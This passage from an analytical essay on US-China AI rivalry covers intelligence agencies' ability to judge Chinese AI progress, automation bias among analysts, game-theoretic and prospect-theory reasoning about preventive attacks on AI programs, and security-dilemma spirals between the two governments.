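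Advocates of restraint also meet an unusual selection of Chinese experts. Zhang has taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. Scientists who accept such invitations probably worry about AI more than most of their colleagues do. Klaassen and McDonald cite a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI last among existential risks, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

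### What outsiders know about Beijing

Outsiders can see only a few of the people who advise China's leaders on AI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, held study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025. Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the first and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang on the day his company released R1 and attended a meeting with Xi Jinping the following month. At least one believer in AGI has therefore attended meetings with both leaders, but outsiders don't know whether he talked about AGI or whether they agreed with him.

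If Xi's advisers do keep their doubts to themselves, foreigners would find it hard to notice, because people in Chinese politics normally agree in public whatever they think in private. Chinese newspapers also often reprint reports from the state news agency, Xinhua, so an American analyst who finds the same sentence about AI in ten newspapers may be reading the words of a single official.

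## Do intelligence agencies know enough about AI to judge a foreign program?

Suppose an informant gives the CIA a document describing how a Chinese company trained its latest model. Someone at the agency has to judge whether the method would work, whether it explains the model's test scores, and whether the stated cost covers the whole project or only the final training run, as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure did. That takes several kinds of expertise, and few people have more than one.

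| Who the agency needs | What they can find out | Who does similar work in public |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who have trained large models | Whether a method works and what it really cost | AI companies, universities |
| Evaluators | What a released model can do | CAISI, UK AISI |
| Chip and energy analysts | How much compute a company has | Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis |
| Technical readers of Chinese | What companies and ministries tell a Chinese audience | CSET, ChinaTalk |
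| Officers with sources inside companies | Unreleased models and private plans | Nobody |

Only the last of these jobs has to be secret, and agencies have to aim it at the right target. Chinese AI companies seem more enthusiastic about AGI than their government is, so an agency with excellent sources in Beijing's ministries could still miss a breakthrough at DeepSeek.

Judging who is ahead also requires knowing what one's own side can do. American intelligence agencies study foreign countries, not American companies, and those companies have stronger models than the ones they release. An analyst could know everything about a Chinese laboratory and still not know how many months it is behind the American companies.

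### The 2026 threat assessment

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best public guide to what U.S. intelligence agencies think about Chinese AI. The 2026 edition is based on information available by 14 March and focuses mainly on threats in the coming year, although the most feared effects of AI may be a decade away.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI featured much more prominently in the new US intelligence report than in the previous two editions. The agencies called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI and wrote that it was spreading AI at scale at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. They gave no probability or level of confidence for either judgment, or for China's aim of leading the world by 2030.

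Nobody seriously disputes that China is the strongest competitor, and the judgment about adoption fits other evidence of Beijing's priorities. But the sentence on adoption lists only China's strengths and omits its shortage of chips. The judgment about China's aims is harder to assess. In 2025 the agencies wrote that China wanted to become the "most influential AI power by 2030," and in 2026 they changed this to "the global AI leader." The wording may have changed because of new evidence or just because someone else drafted it, and the public can't tell which.

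The classified version may include confidence levels missing from the public one. Agencies also get little credit for public caution. The National Interest (2026) graded parts of the assessment highly but complained that it "hedges on the most pressing threats," including how a crisis over Taiwan would most likely unfold.

### Who tests the models

The American government's most visible expertise in foreign AI is outside the intelligence agencies, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Because Chinese companies release many of their models openly, CAISI can run them on its own computers, as it did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Outsiders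 can read its reports and challenge most of its methods, which they can't do with a secret intelligence estimate.

However, CAISI can't test unreleased models, and a test score doesn't show what a company plans to do next. If Beijing limits exports of its most advanced models, as it was reportedly considering in 2026, CAISI could lose much of its information about Chinese AI, and the intelligence agencies would have to get that information by spying.

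Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the science ministry. It has hired from AI companies and offered technical staff more than most civil servants earn. Britain also has less at stake in the ranking of American and Chinese models, although it is a close American ally and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The institute's agreement with CAISI about Kimi K3 is therefore somewhat reassuring, but the two did that assessment together, so it counts as only one test.

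### What Congress asked for

Kraus (2026) writes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has come through the annual defense bill. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025, contains that year's intelligence act. It bans the use of DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems and has sections on AI security guidance and on a "mission manager" for China.

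Congress showed more interest in learning about Chinese biotechnology than about Chinese AI. The act has sections on biotechnology talent in the agencies, on gaps in what they know about Chinese investment, and on a National Intelligence Estimate of China's advances in biotechnology. Its AI sections mostly concern how American agencies protect and use AI. None of the section headings mentions an estimate of Chinese AI or the recruitment of AI specialists, though Congress may have requested both in the act's classified annex.

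Agencies don't always do what Congress orders, either. The House and Senate committees complained in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* that a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, required by the previous year's act, still didn't exist.

One of the new requirements could help with biased estimates. Five agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the CIA, must survey their analysts once a year for two years. The survey covers whether analysts see bias or politicization and which kinds of report are most prone to it. Congress will learn something useful if analysts who work on China or technology answer differently from their colleagues.

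### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, which he calls the "Super Intelligence Force." Clayton had succeeded Tulsi Gabbard as director that summer. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

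The new federal AI task force's announced work is domestic, although the choice of an intelligence chief to lead it might suggest that it will study foreign programs. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead and talking to groups including consumers, religious groups and companies. Two weeks later, it was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026). It also works alongside six AI developers on a voluntary accord, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

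Clayton's new job could help the agencies, because it gives their director regular contact with the people who understand AI best. The task force also includes Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, who could make it easier to hire specialists. But Clayton now oversees estimates of Chinese AI while leading a policy meant to keep the United States ahead of it. An estimate that China was catching up could suggest that his policy was failing, or that the task force needed more power. Analysts might feel pressure to understate or overstate China's progress, even if Clayton didn't intend it.

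### Two diagnoses, four years apart

In January 2021 a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that the agencies were "flatly behind the technology curve." Its report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, blamed culture more than technology. It said the agencies resisted change, relied on traditional methods and were reluctant to use outside information. Its more than 100 recommendations included doubling the number of posts for collecting scientific and technical intelligence by 2023 and making foreign science and technology a core subject for analysts.

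Avril Haines, who had co-chaired the task force until July 2020, became director of national intelligence the same month the report came out, which put her in a good position to act on its proposals. In October 2021 the CIA set up one mission center for China and another for technology and other global issues. Whether the agencies doubled the posts is secret.

Four years later, as Haines was leaving office, the Special Competitive Studies Project made much the same complaint in a memo to the incoming president, *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*. The group argued that most collection and analysis still went to traditional threats. It thought commercial and independent researchers were ahead of the agencies on some subjects, including Chinese chip production. It proposed regular "net assessments" comparing American and foreign technology, with a yearly briefing for Congress and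 the public. These assessments would address the problem that intelligence agencies don't study their own country.

The two reports are not fully independent. Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the work of the national AI commission he had chaired, and the CSIS task force acknowledged relying on that commission's work. The CSIS sponsors also included companies that sell technology and services to the government, such as Booz Allen Hamilton. Still, the CSIS group included a former acting director of the CIA and a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, who knew the agencies well and had no obvious reason to criticize them unfairly.

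The agencies' coordinating office has since been shrinking. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the office to get a new center for open-source intelligence, with at least 100 more employees. In August 2025 Gabbard instead announced that she would cut the office's staff by more than 40 percent. Outsiders can't tell how many of those who left understood AI, or whether other agencies gained specialists in the meantime, because agencies don't publish these numbers.

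Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any government AGI project include a specialized body to track rivals' AI progress. Its staff could learn from the project's engineers, who would know what a training effort looks like from the inside. But like the Air Force's missile forecasters, the staff would work for an organization whose budget depended on having a rival.

### Why specialists are hard to hire and easy to mislead

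Most of the people who can judge a new training method work for AI companies. The top salary on the standard federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, and leading companies pay experienced researchers several times that. New recruits also need a security clearance, which can take many months. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, so if a researcher leaves an American company in January and can't read classified reports until October, the methods they know best may already be in use in China.

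As a partial remedy, the 2026 act requires the director of national intelligence to study whether people who left the agencies within the past five years could keep their security clearances. If they could, an analyst could spend two years at an AI company and return without having to be cleared again. This could also produce advisers who work for a company while judging its competitors.

Agencies that can't hire enough specialists have to ask AI companies, which have a stake in the answer. A laboratory that accuses a Chinese rival of copying its models, for example, may be right but would also benefit from restrictions on the rival. The agencies are also becoming bigger customers of these companies. According to ExecutiveGov, the House intelligence committee approved a large increase in fiscal 2027 funding for access to frontier models. An agency could reduce the risk of biased advice by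 putting the same technical question to a company, a university and CAISI separately and asking each for its evidence.

Both reform groups thought agencies undervalued open sources. This habit is especially harmful when assessing AI, because Chinese laboratories publish papers and models that reveal more about their methods than most informants could. Agencies can also trust a secret report too much because it was hard to get. But reading open sources well takes technical knowledge and time, as Kassel showed when he judged Soviet cybernetics better than the CIA had from similar publications.

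### What Chinese agencies can see

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China has collected foreign research for the country's scientists and officials since 1956. Chinese analysts also have a language advantage, because far more Chinese specialists read English than American specialists read Chinese.

Testing is harder for Chinese evaluators. The strongest American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so evaluators there can't study the weights and have to reach the models indirectly. If American accusations of copying are true, some Chinese companies have queried those models on a huge scale and probably know their abilities well. Chinese officials who want that knowledge have to get it from companies that want chips and money from Beijing, which is the reverse of the problem American officials face. It is not public how many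 AI specialists the Ministry of State Security employs or whether anyone listens to them.

### When the analyst's assistant is an AI

American agencies are also using AI to make up for a shortage of experts. A model can translate thousands of Chinese papers and pick out the important ones. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice from a machine.

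In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. The chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little and 16 percent for those who knew the most.

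A one-day AI course might therefore make an agency's analysts more trusting. This is tentative, because the experiment compared different people and didn't train anyone. Participants were also right to change their answers when the advice was correct. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the results for experts are based on few people.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for other differences, the figures were about 8 and 18 percent. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser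 had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the public.

Training may explain the cadets' results, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which looks like severe algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of rounds with AI advice is

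236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The 516 rounds therefore seem to include rounds where the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

Intelligence analysts may be more vulnerable than either group. Participants in the easier rounds could check the airplane against a guide, but analysts have no comparable guide to Xi Jinping's intentions. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found more automation bias when tools were always highly accurate than when their accuracy varied. A better translation model could therefore make analysts less careful. Analysts who all use the same model will also tend to share its mistakes.

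The airplane task could not measure what happens when a machine fails to flag something important. If a model sorts 10,000 Chinese papers and misses the one that describes a new training method, the analyst has no bad advice to reject and will probably never open the paper.

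## When does fear of falling behind make an attack look attractive?

A government that believes a rival is about to pull ahead permanently may consider stopping it by force. A state attacks preventively to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, and preemptively when it expects to be attacked very soon and tries to strike first.

A preventive attack on an AI program might not look much like a war. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets including data centers, chip factories, power plants, the models, and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, but also hacking, sabotage, assassination or threats.

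### Why a rational state might fight now

War destroys things that both sides value, so two sensible governments should prefer a deal that gives each about what it could expect from fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they may fail to reach one. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate that strength. They may also face a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger can't make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is strong.

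Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 this decade and another 100 next decade. A war now would give the winner everything in both decades, but each side would lose 10 in the fighting. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning now but would have only a 20 percent chance next decade.

Fight now: 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130

Best peaceful deal: 100 + (0.2 × 100 − 10) = 110

The rising state can offer at most the whole 100 this decade. Next decade it will concede only 10, because that is all the declining state could then expect from fighting. The declining state expects to get more by attacking now, so it attacks. Both states would be better off than in a war if the rising state promised to hand over 40 next decade and did so, but by then nothing would make it keep that promise.

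Neither state in this example is angry or misinformed, but real governments have to estimate these figures, and a bad estimate can cause a war. If the declining state would actually have a 50 percent chance of winning next decade, the peaceful deal would be worth 140 and the state should accept it. A government that mistook that 50 percent for 20 would start a war even though peace was the better choice.

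*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that superintelligence would make the commitment problem especially severe. Other countries normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, but they couldn't punish one that had become stronger than all of them. According to the essay, a country that built superintelligence alone would probably become that powerful. Someone who doubts this has much less reason to expect a preventive war.

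The political scientist Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars are usually started by strong states that expect to decline. In 1914, for example, German generals feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to beat. On this theory the United States, which leads in AI, might be more likely to attack than China, but only if its leaders expected the country to lose that lead and much of its power with it.

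### What prospect theory adds

Fearon's states care only about how much they end up with. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments, says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, and each further unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of a gain or loss of size x as

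gain: x^0.88

loss: −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose a leader expects to lose 50 by doing nothing, while an attack would bring an even chance of losing 100 or losing nothing.

Do nothing: −2.25 × 50^0.88 ≈ −70

Attack: 0.5 × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) ≈ −65

The expected loss is 50 either way, but loss framing makes the attack look better, because losing 100 doesn't feel twice as bad as losing 50. The effect is modest on its own, since the leader would stop preferring the attack if the chance of losing 100 rose above about 54 percent.

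The choice of reference point can matter much more. Suppose the state now has 100, peaceful decline would leave it with 50, and an attack would leave it with either 100 or nothing. A leader who compares these outcomes with today's 100 will attack if the chance of success is above 46 percent. A leader who faces the same outcomes but has already accepted 50 as the country's future position sees an attack as a gamble between gaining 50 and losing 50, and will attack only if the chance of success is above 69 percent.

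### Why both sides may feel they are losing

People often judge gains and losses against what they have now, but they may also use what they once had, what they expected or what they think they deserve. They tend to get used to gains faster than to losses. An American official who remembers the three-year lead that some experts saw in 2022 may therefore count today's lead of several months as a loss. A Chinese official may feel a loss because China can't buy the best American chips, or because it may miss its goal for 2030.

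Both could also feel they are gaining. The American could look at the huge growth in computing power at home, and the Chinese official could look at how far China's models have come since 2022. Which comparison they make probably depends partly on how their colleagues talk. If everyone in a ministry speaks of a race that only one country can win, second place feels like a loss even when the country is richer and safer than before.

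It is hard to show that loss framing has caused a war. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japanese leaders chose to attack a much stronger country rather than accept a decline they found intolerable. That looks like a gamble to avoid a loss, and it helps explain the mistake of Americans who assumed that a weaker Japan would avoid war. But a commitment problem could explain the same decision, since Japan was losing strength every month and had little reason to trust American promises. To tell the two explanations apart, historians would need to know what odds Japanese leaders gave themselves and whether they would have accepted those odds if they had not felt they were losing.

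The laboratory evidence is a weak guide to such decisions. The 1992 estimates came from 25 graduate students who compared gambles over sums of up to a few hundred dollars. The experimenters told them the odds and which outcomes were losses, while a president has to work out both. Kertzer's research does suggest that officials and groups are about as prone to this habit as anyone else. The bigger problem is that anyone who knows how a decision turned out can usually find a reference point that fits it. To test the theory, a historian has to establish from records what the leader was measuring gains and losses against before the decision.

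### Do states jump through windows?

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state expects to be weaker than its rival and so open to attack or coercion, which gives the rival a window of opportunity. Richard Ned Lebow concluded in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) that states usually don't attack when they have one. In 1905, revolution and defeat by Japan had left Russia weak, which gave Germany an excellent chance to attack France. Germany didn't go to war until 1914, when Russia had recovered. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during the years when it had far more nuclear weapons.

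Stephen Van Evera took the contrary view in *Causes of War* (1999), arguing that windows are an important cause of war and also make governments rush their diplomacy. He thought leaders often greatly overestimate the size of these windows or see ones that don't exist.

Lebow and Van Evera could both be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 rivalries with a window led to 5 wars, and 1,000 rivalries without one led to 3. Only 5 percent of the windows led to war, which supports Lebow. But five of the eight wars followed a window, and a window made war about 17 times as likely, which supports Van Evera. Real counts are less clear-cut, because historians will look harder for a window when they know a war followed.

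Misjudging a rival's progress can also keep the peace. Some Americans talked of preventive war in the late 1940s, but the US government wrongly expected its atomic monopoly to last until 1953, so it had little reason to hurry. A more accurate estimate would have given it much less time to act before the monopoly ended, which might have made an attack more tempting.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Under their proposal, no state would try to dominate the others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if that failed, by damaging its data centers. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and thought something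 like it was already taking shape.

The proposal to deter attempts at superintelligence by threatening sabotage depends heavily on what governments perceive. A state will sabotage its rival only if it believes that superintelligence would bring dominance, notices the attempt in time and can tell it from an ordinary commercial project. The rival has to expect the sabotage, and both states need a similar idea of what would provoke it. Nuclear deterrence depends less on perception, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack on a city for a commercial activity.

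*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay critical of MAIM, argues that these conditions won't hold because there is no obvious point at which to attack and intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war. The timing problem seems especially serious, since outsiders can misjudge a program's position by several months and the intelligence explosion that some people expect might take only six. A saboteur would probably act too late, or too early against a project that was no threat. The essay also says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That matters less if most of the important work happens at a few sites.

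IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that the same logic could apply to other countries, such as Russia, which may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project because it can't otherwise compete in AI. It also notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States. A foreign government trying to detect an American bid for dominance would therefore have to judge what OpenAI or Anthropic intends, and whether Washington could stop the company.

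### When would an attack make sense?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

Their reasoning turns on four things, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a version of the paper: what kind of shift in power a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Put roughly, an attack looks worthwhile when

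harm from domination × chance the rival would inflict it × chance an attack would prevent it > cost of attacking

Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, there is a 30 percent chance of it happening, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit of attacking is 15. The attack itself would do the state 5 units of harm, and a 2 percent chance of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 adds another 20. The expected harm of 25 exceeds the benefit, so attacking is a bad idea. Against a rival without nuclear weapons, the harm would be only 5, and an attack would look worthwhile. But a leader who thought domination was twice as likely would expect a benefit of 30, and might attack even a nuclear power. Mirror imaging or worst-case analysis could lead a leader to overestimate the likelihood by that much.

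Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies is plausible. Before AGI exists, an attacker has to act on forecasts about it. A country that already had AGI would know its value and might expect its new abilities to make an attack easier and more effective. It would also have a monopoly to lose, so loss framing would favor an attack too. But a country that far ahead might feel safe enough to wait.

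Beliefs about AGI affect every part of the calculation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A more aggressive response isn't necessarily an attack, and the participants didn't have to live with the results. Still, skipping the normal procedures would leave less time to question the estimate.

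Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that leaders need to understand how powerful AI may become, but that the more they believe AI will be powerful, the more likely they are to consider an attack.

### The argument that a race invites war

Katzke and Futerman see war as one danger of a race to superintelligence. They argue that a threatened rival might attack with hackers or conventional missiles, hoping the fighting would stay limited. They quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," a prospect that Chinese and Russian leaders could reasonably find alarming.

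They think a country could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't realize how important superintelligence was, didn't know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. They think such a large project is unlikely to stay secret, and they assume that governments that knew about it would understand the stakes.

Some misperceptions make war less likely. A Chinese leader who wrongly thought China was about to overtake the United States, or who dismissed superintelligence as science fiction, would have little reason to attack. More accurate estimates could remove these reasons for restraint. The LessWrong essay likewise favors openness about AI capabilities but admits that a country might become more worried once it learned how far ahead its rival was.

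Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race because they think superintelligence would bring victory over any military should also expect rivals to resist. They don't claim to know that it would bring such a victory. Their argument is a good reply to someone who believes in decisive advantage, but it has little force against someone who wants the United States to stay ahead for ordinary economic reasons. It also includes no estimate of how often a threatened state would attack.

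### Why leaders might hold back

The risk of nuclear retaliation is the strongest reason to doubt that the United States or China would openly attack the other's AI program. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still take that risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, whereas a president considering an attack on an AI program would probably have only a disputed estimate of what the program was about to achieve.

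Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can prevail even if it is weaker. Nuclear weapons are therefore less reassuring when leaders believe a rival's AI threatens their country's survival, because those leaders may accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

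Prospect theory gives a reason for caution that loss framing alone would miss. Kahneman and Tversky found that people often overweight small probabilities. Their 1992 estimates imply that people treat a 1 percent chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4 percent. Suppose a leader can accept a sure loss of 50 or launch an attack with a 1 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 5,000. The expected loss is 50 either way, but overweighting the 1 percent chance makes the attack look worse.

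Accept the loss: about −70

Attack, taking the 1 percent at face value: about −40

Attack, treating the 1 percent as 4 percent: about −161

Loss framing alone makes the attack look attractive, but the fuller theory strongly favors holding back. But people sometimes ignore very small risks, and a leader who did so would find the attack attractive again.

Nuclear weapons are less useful for deterring hacking and quiet sabotage. Mueller thinks some attacks are surely too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous is hard to deter with any kind of threat. Threats to retaliate in kind may also fail against the country that is behind, which might be willing to lose some of its own data centers if the leader lost more valuable ones. But small attacks usually achieve less, and Mueller warns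 that they could escalate into larger ones.

Even a successful attack might not delay a rival's program for long. If the program's computing power doubled every seven months, as the size of the largest AI data center has, destroying half of it would set the program back only about seven months. The delay could be longer if chips were scarce, or shorter if the attack convinced the victim to spend far more. Bombing a data center also doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere or what the engineers know. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear weapons program.

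China may not want to attack. Mueller, like Gwern, suggests that its leaders might be content to follow the Americans to AGI, in which case they would rather steal American research than bomb it. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a more likely place for a war to start. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Fear of falling behind in AI might be only one of several reasons to fight there.

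A government can try to make an attack on its AI program less attractive by making it harder to carry out. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersing data centers and protecting them well, so that no single site is essential. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, whether or not the United States wins the race. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest reducing the rival's fear instead, by showing that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. The two approaches can conflict, because Chinese leaders who could no longer threaten American data centers would have to trust American promises of restraint, which brings back Fearon's commitment problem.

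## How do two rivals' misjudgments reinforce each other?

Chinese or American leaders who distrust the other country won't believe its promises of restraint. Each government judges its rival partly by the rival's actions, but many of those are responses to its own actions. One government's misjudgment can therefore lead it to act in ways that seem to confirm the other's.

Two states can reinforce each other's misjudgments even if both only want to be safe. In 1978 Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. A country that builds data centers to avoid depending on a rival's AI may alarm the rival, which then builds more of its own.

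### When pressure works and when it backfires

In his 1976 book, Jervis set out two models of how such conflicts develop. In the spiral model, both states are frightened and neither plans to attack. When one puts pressure on the other, the second becomes more afraid and hostile, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Proponents of this model often cite the years before the First World War. In the deterrence model, one state really is ambitious and treats a concession as a sign of weakness. The standard example is Hitler, who occupied Prague within six months after Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland in 1938.

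The two models imply opposite policies. If Beijing is frightened, easing the American chip controls might calm it, and tightening them would make it more hostile. If Beijing is ambitious, easing them would strengthen it and encourage it to ask for more. An official can't choose well without knowing what Beijing wants, which is one of the hardest things for governments to judge. Beijing's reaction to pressure is a limited guide, because a frightened state and an ambitious one might both respond by building up their strength.

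### Why each side thinks its motives are obvious

Jervis added a psychological step that makes spirals worse. Leaders who know their own intentions are defensive tend to assume that the rival knows it too. If the rival arms anyway, they conclude it can't be acting out of fear and must have aggressive aims.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is aggressive, and Beijing then launches a drive to make its own AI chips. With invented numbers, an aggressive China would do this 90 percent of the time. A defensive China would do it 80 percent of the time if it feared losing its supply, but only 20 percent of the time if it felt safe. An official who realizes that American controls have frightened Beijing should hardly change the estimate:

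0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

An official who assumes Beijing feels safe will become much more suspicious:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The second official applied Bayes' rule correctly but is wrong about what Beijing thinks of Washington. If that official tightens the controls, a frightened Beijing will have more reason to hurry, and its hurry will look like further evidence of aggression.

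### What restraint can reveal

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that states can spiral without any such mistake. In his models, each state is unsure of the other's motives and of what the other believes about its own. Either may arm out of caution and make the other more suspicious, even though both are reasoning well. They can stop the spiral with costly signals, steps whose drawbacks a peaceful state would accept but an aggressive one usually would not.

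Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the United States is mainly defensive. A friendly speech from Washington should not change that estimate, since an aggressive government would give one too. An offer to let inspectors into the largest American data centers would be more informative. If a defensive United States would make the offer 40 percent of the time and an aggressive one 5 percent, the offer should raise the official's estimate to 89 percent. If no offer comes, the estimate should fall to 39 percent, even though a defensive United States would usually not make one.

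Charles Glaser, another political scientist, stressed that the best policy depends on circumstances. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) draws on Glaser to point out that making a rival less secure isn't always bad, since it can deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Arming can be sensible even if the rival will respond, but in other cases restraint or arms control works better.

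Neither scholar thinks every conflict is a misunderstanding. Kydd argued that Western mistrust of the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War was probably justified, and that Gorbachev later overcame it with concessions an aggressive Soviet leader would have been unlikely to make.

### How Chinese defense writers saw American AI

The best evidence from the Chinese side is a Lancaster University study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. It covers 140 articles from China's largest academic database, all published between 1988 and 2022 with the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The articles' writers were mainly military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics.

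Chinese strategists showed little interest in military AI until 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many of them took as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Se-dol. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so during a war. Of the 140 articles, 90 mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined.

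Beijing published its national AI plan in July 2017. The Lancaster study presents it largely as an imitation of two reports the White House had issued the year before. Many Americans took the plan for a centrally directed master plan, and by 2019 some were saying that China was winning or had already won. Chinese writers, meanwhile, described their own military AI as "relatively lagging behind." Although the two countries can't both have been behind, people in each used the other's supposed lead to demand more effort at home.

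The study's sample probably exaggerates Chinese alarm. People who write about military AI tend to believe in it, and some of these writers worked for defense companies that stood to gain from new programs. A few disagreed, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI too hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder." Frequent mentions of the United States don't prove fear either, since an ambitious country would study the leader just as closely. The study shows that American moves alarmed Chinese specialists, but not that alarm was Beijing's only motive. China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 went beyond catching up.

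### How Washington lost confidence in Chinese companies

China's 2017 plan also called for closer links between civilian companies and the armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that such links made American officials less able to tell peaceful Chinese technology from military technology, so they restricted more of it.

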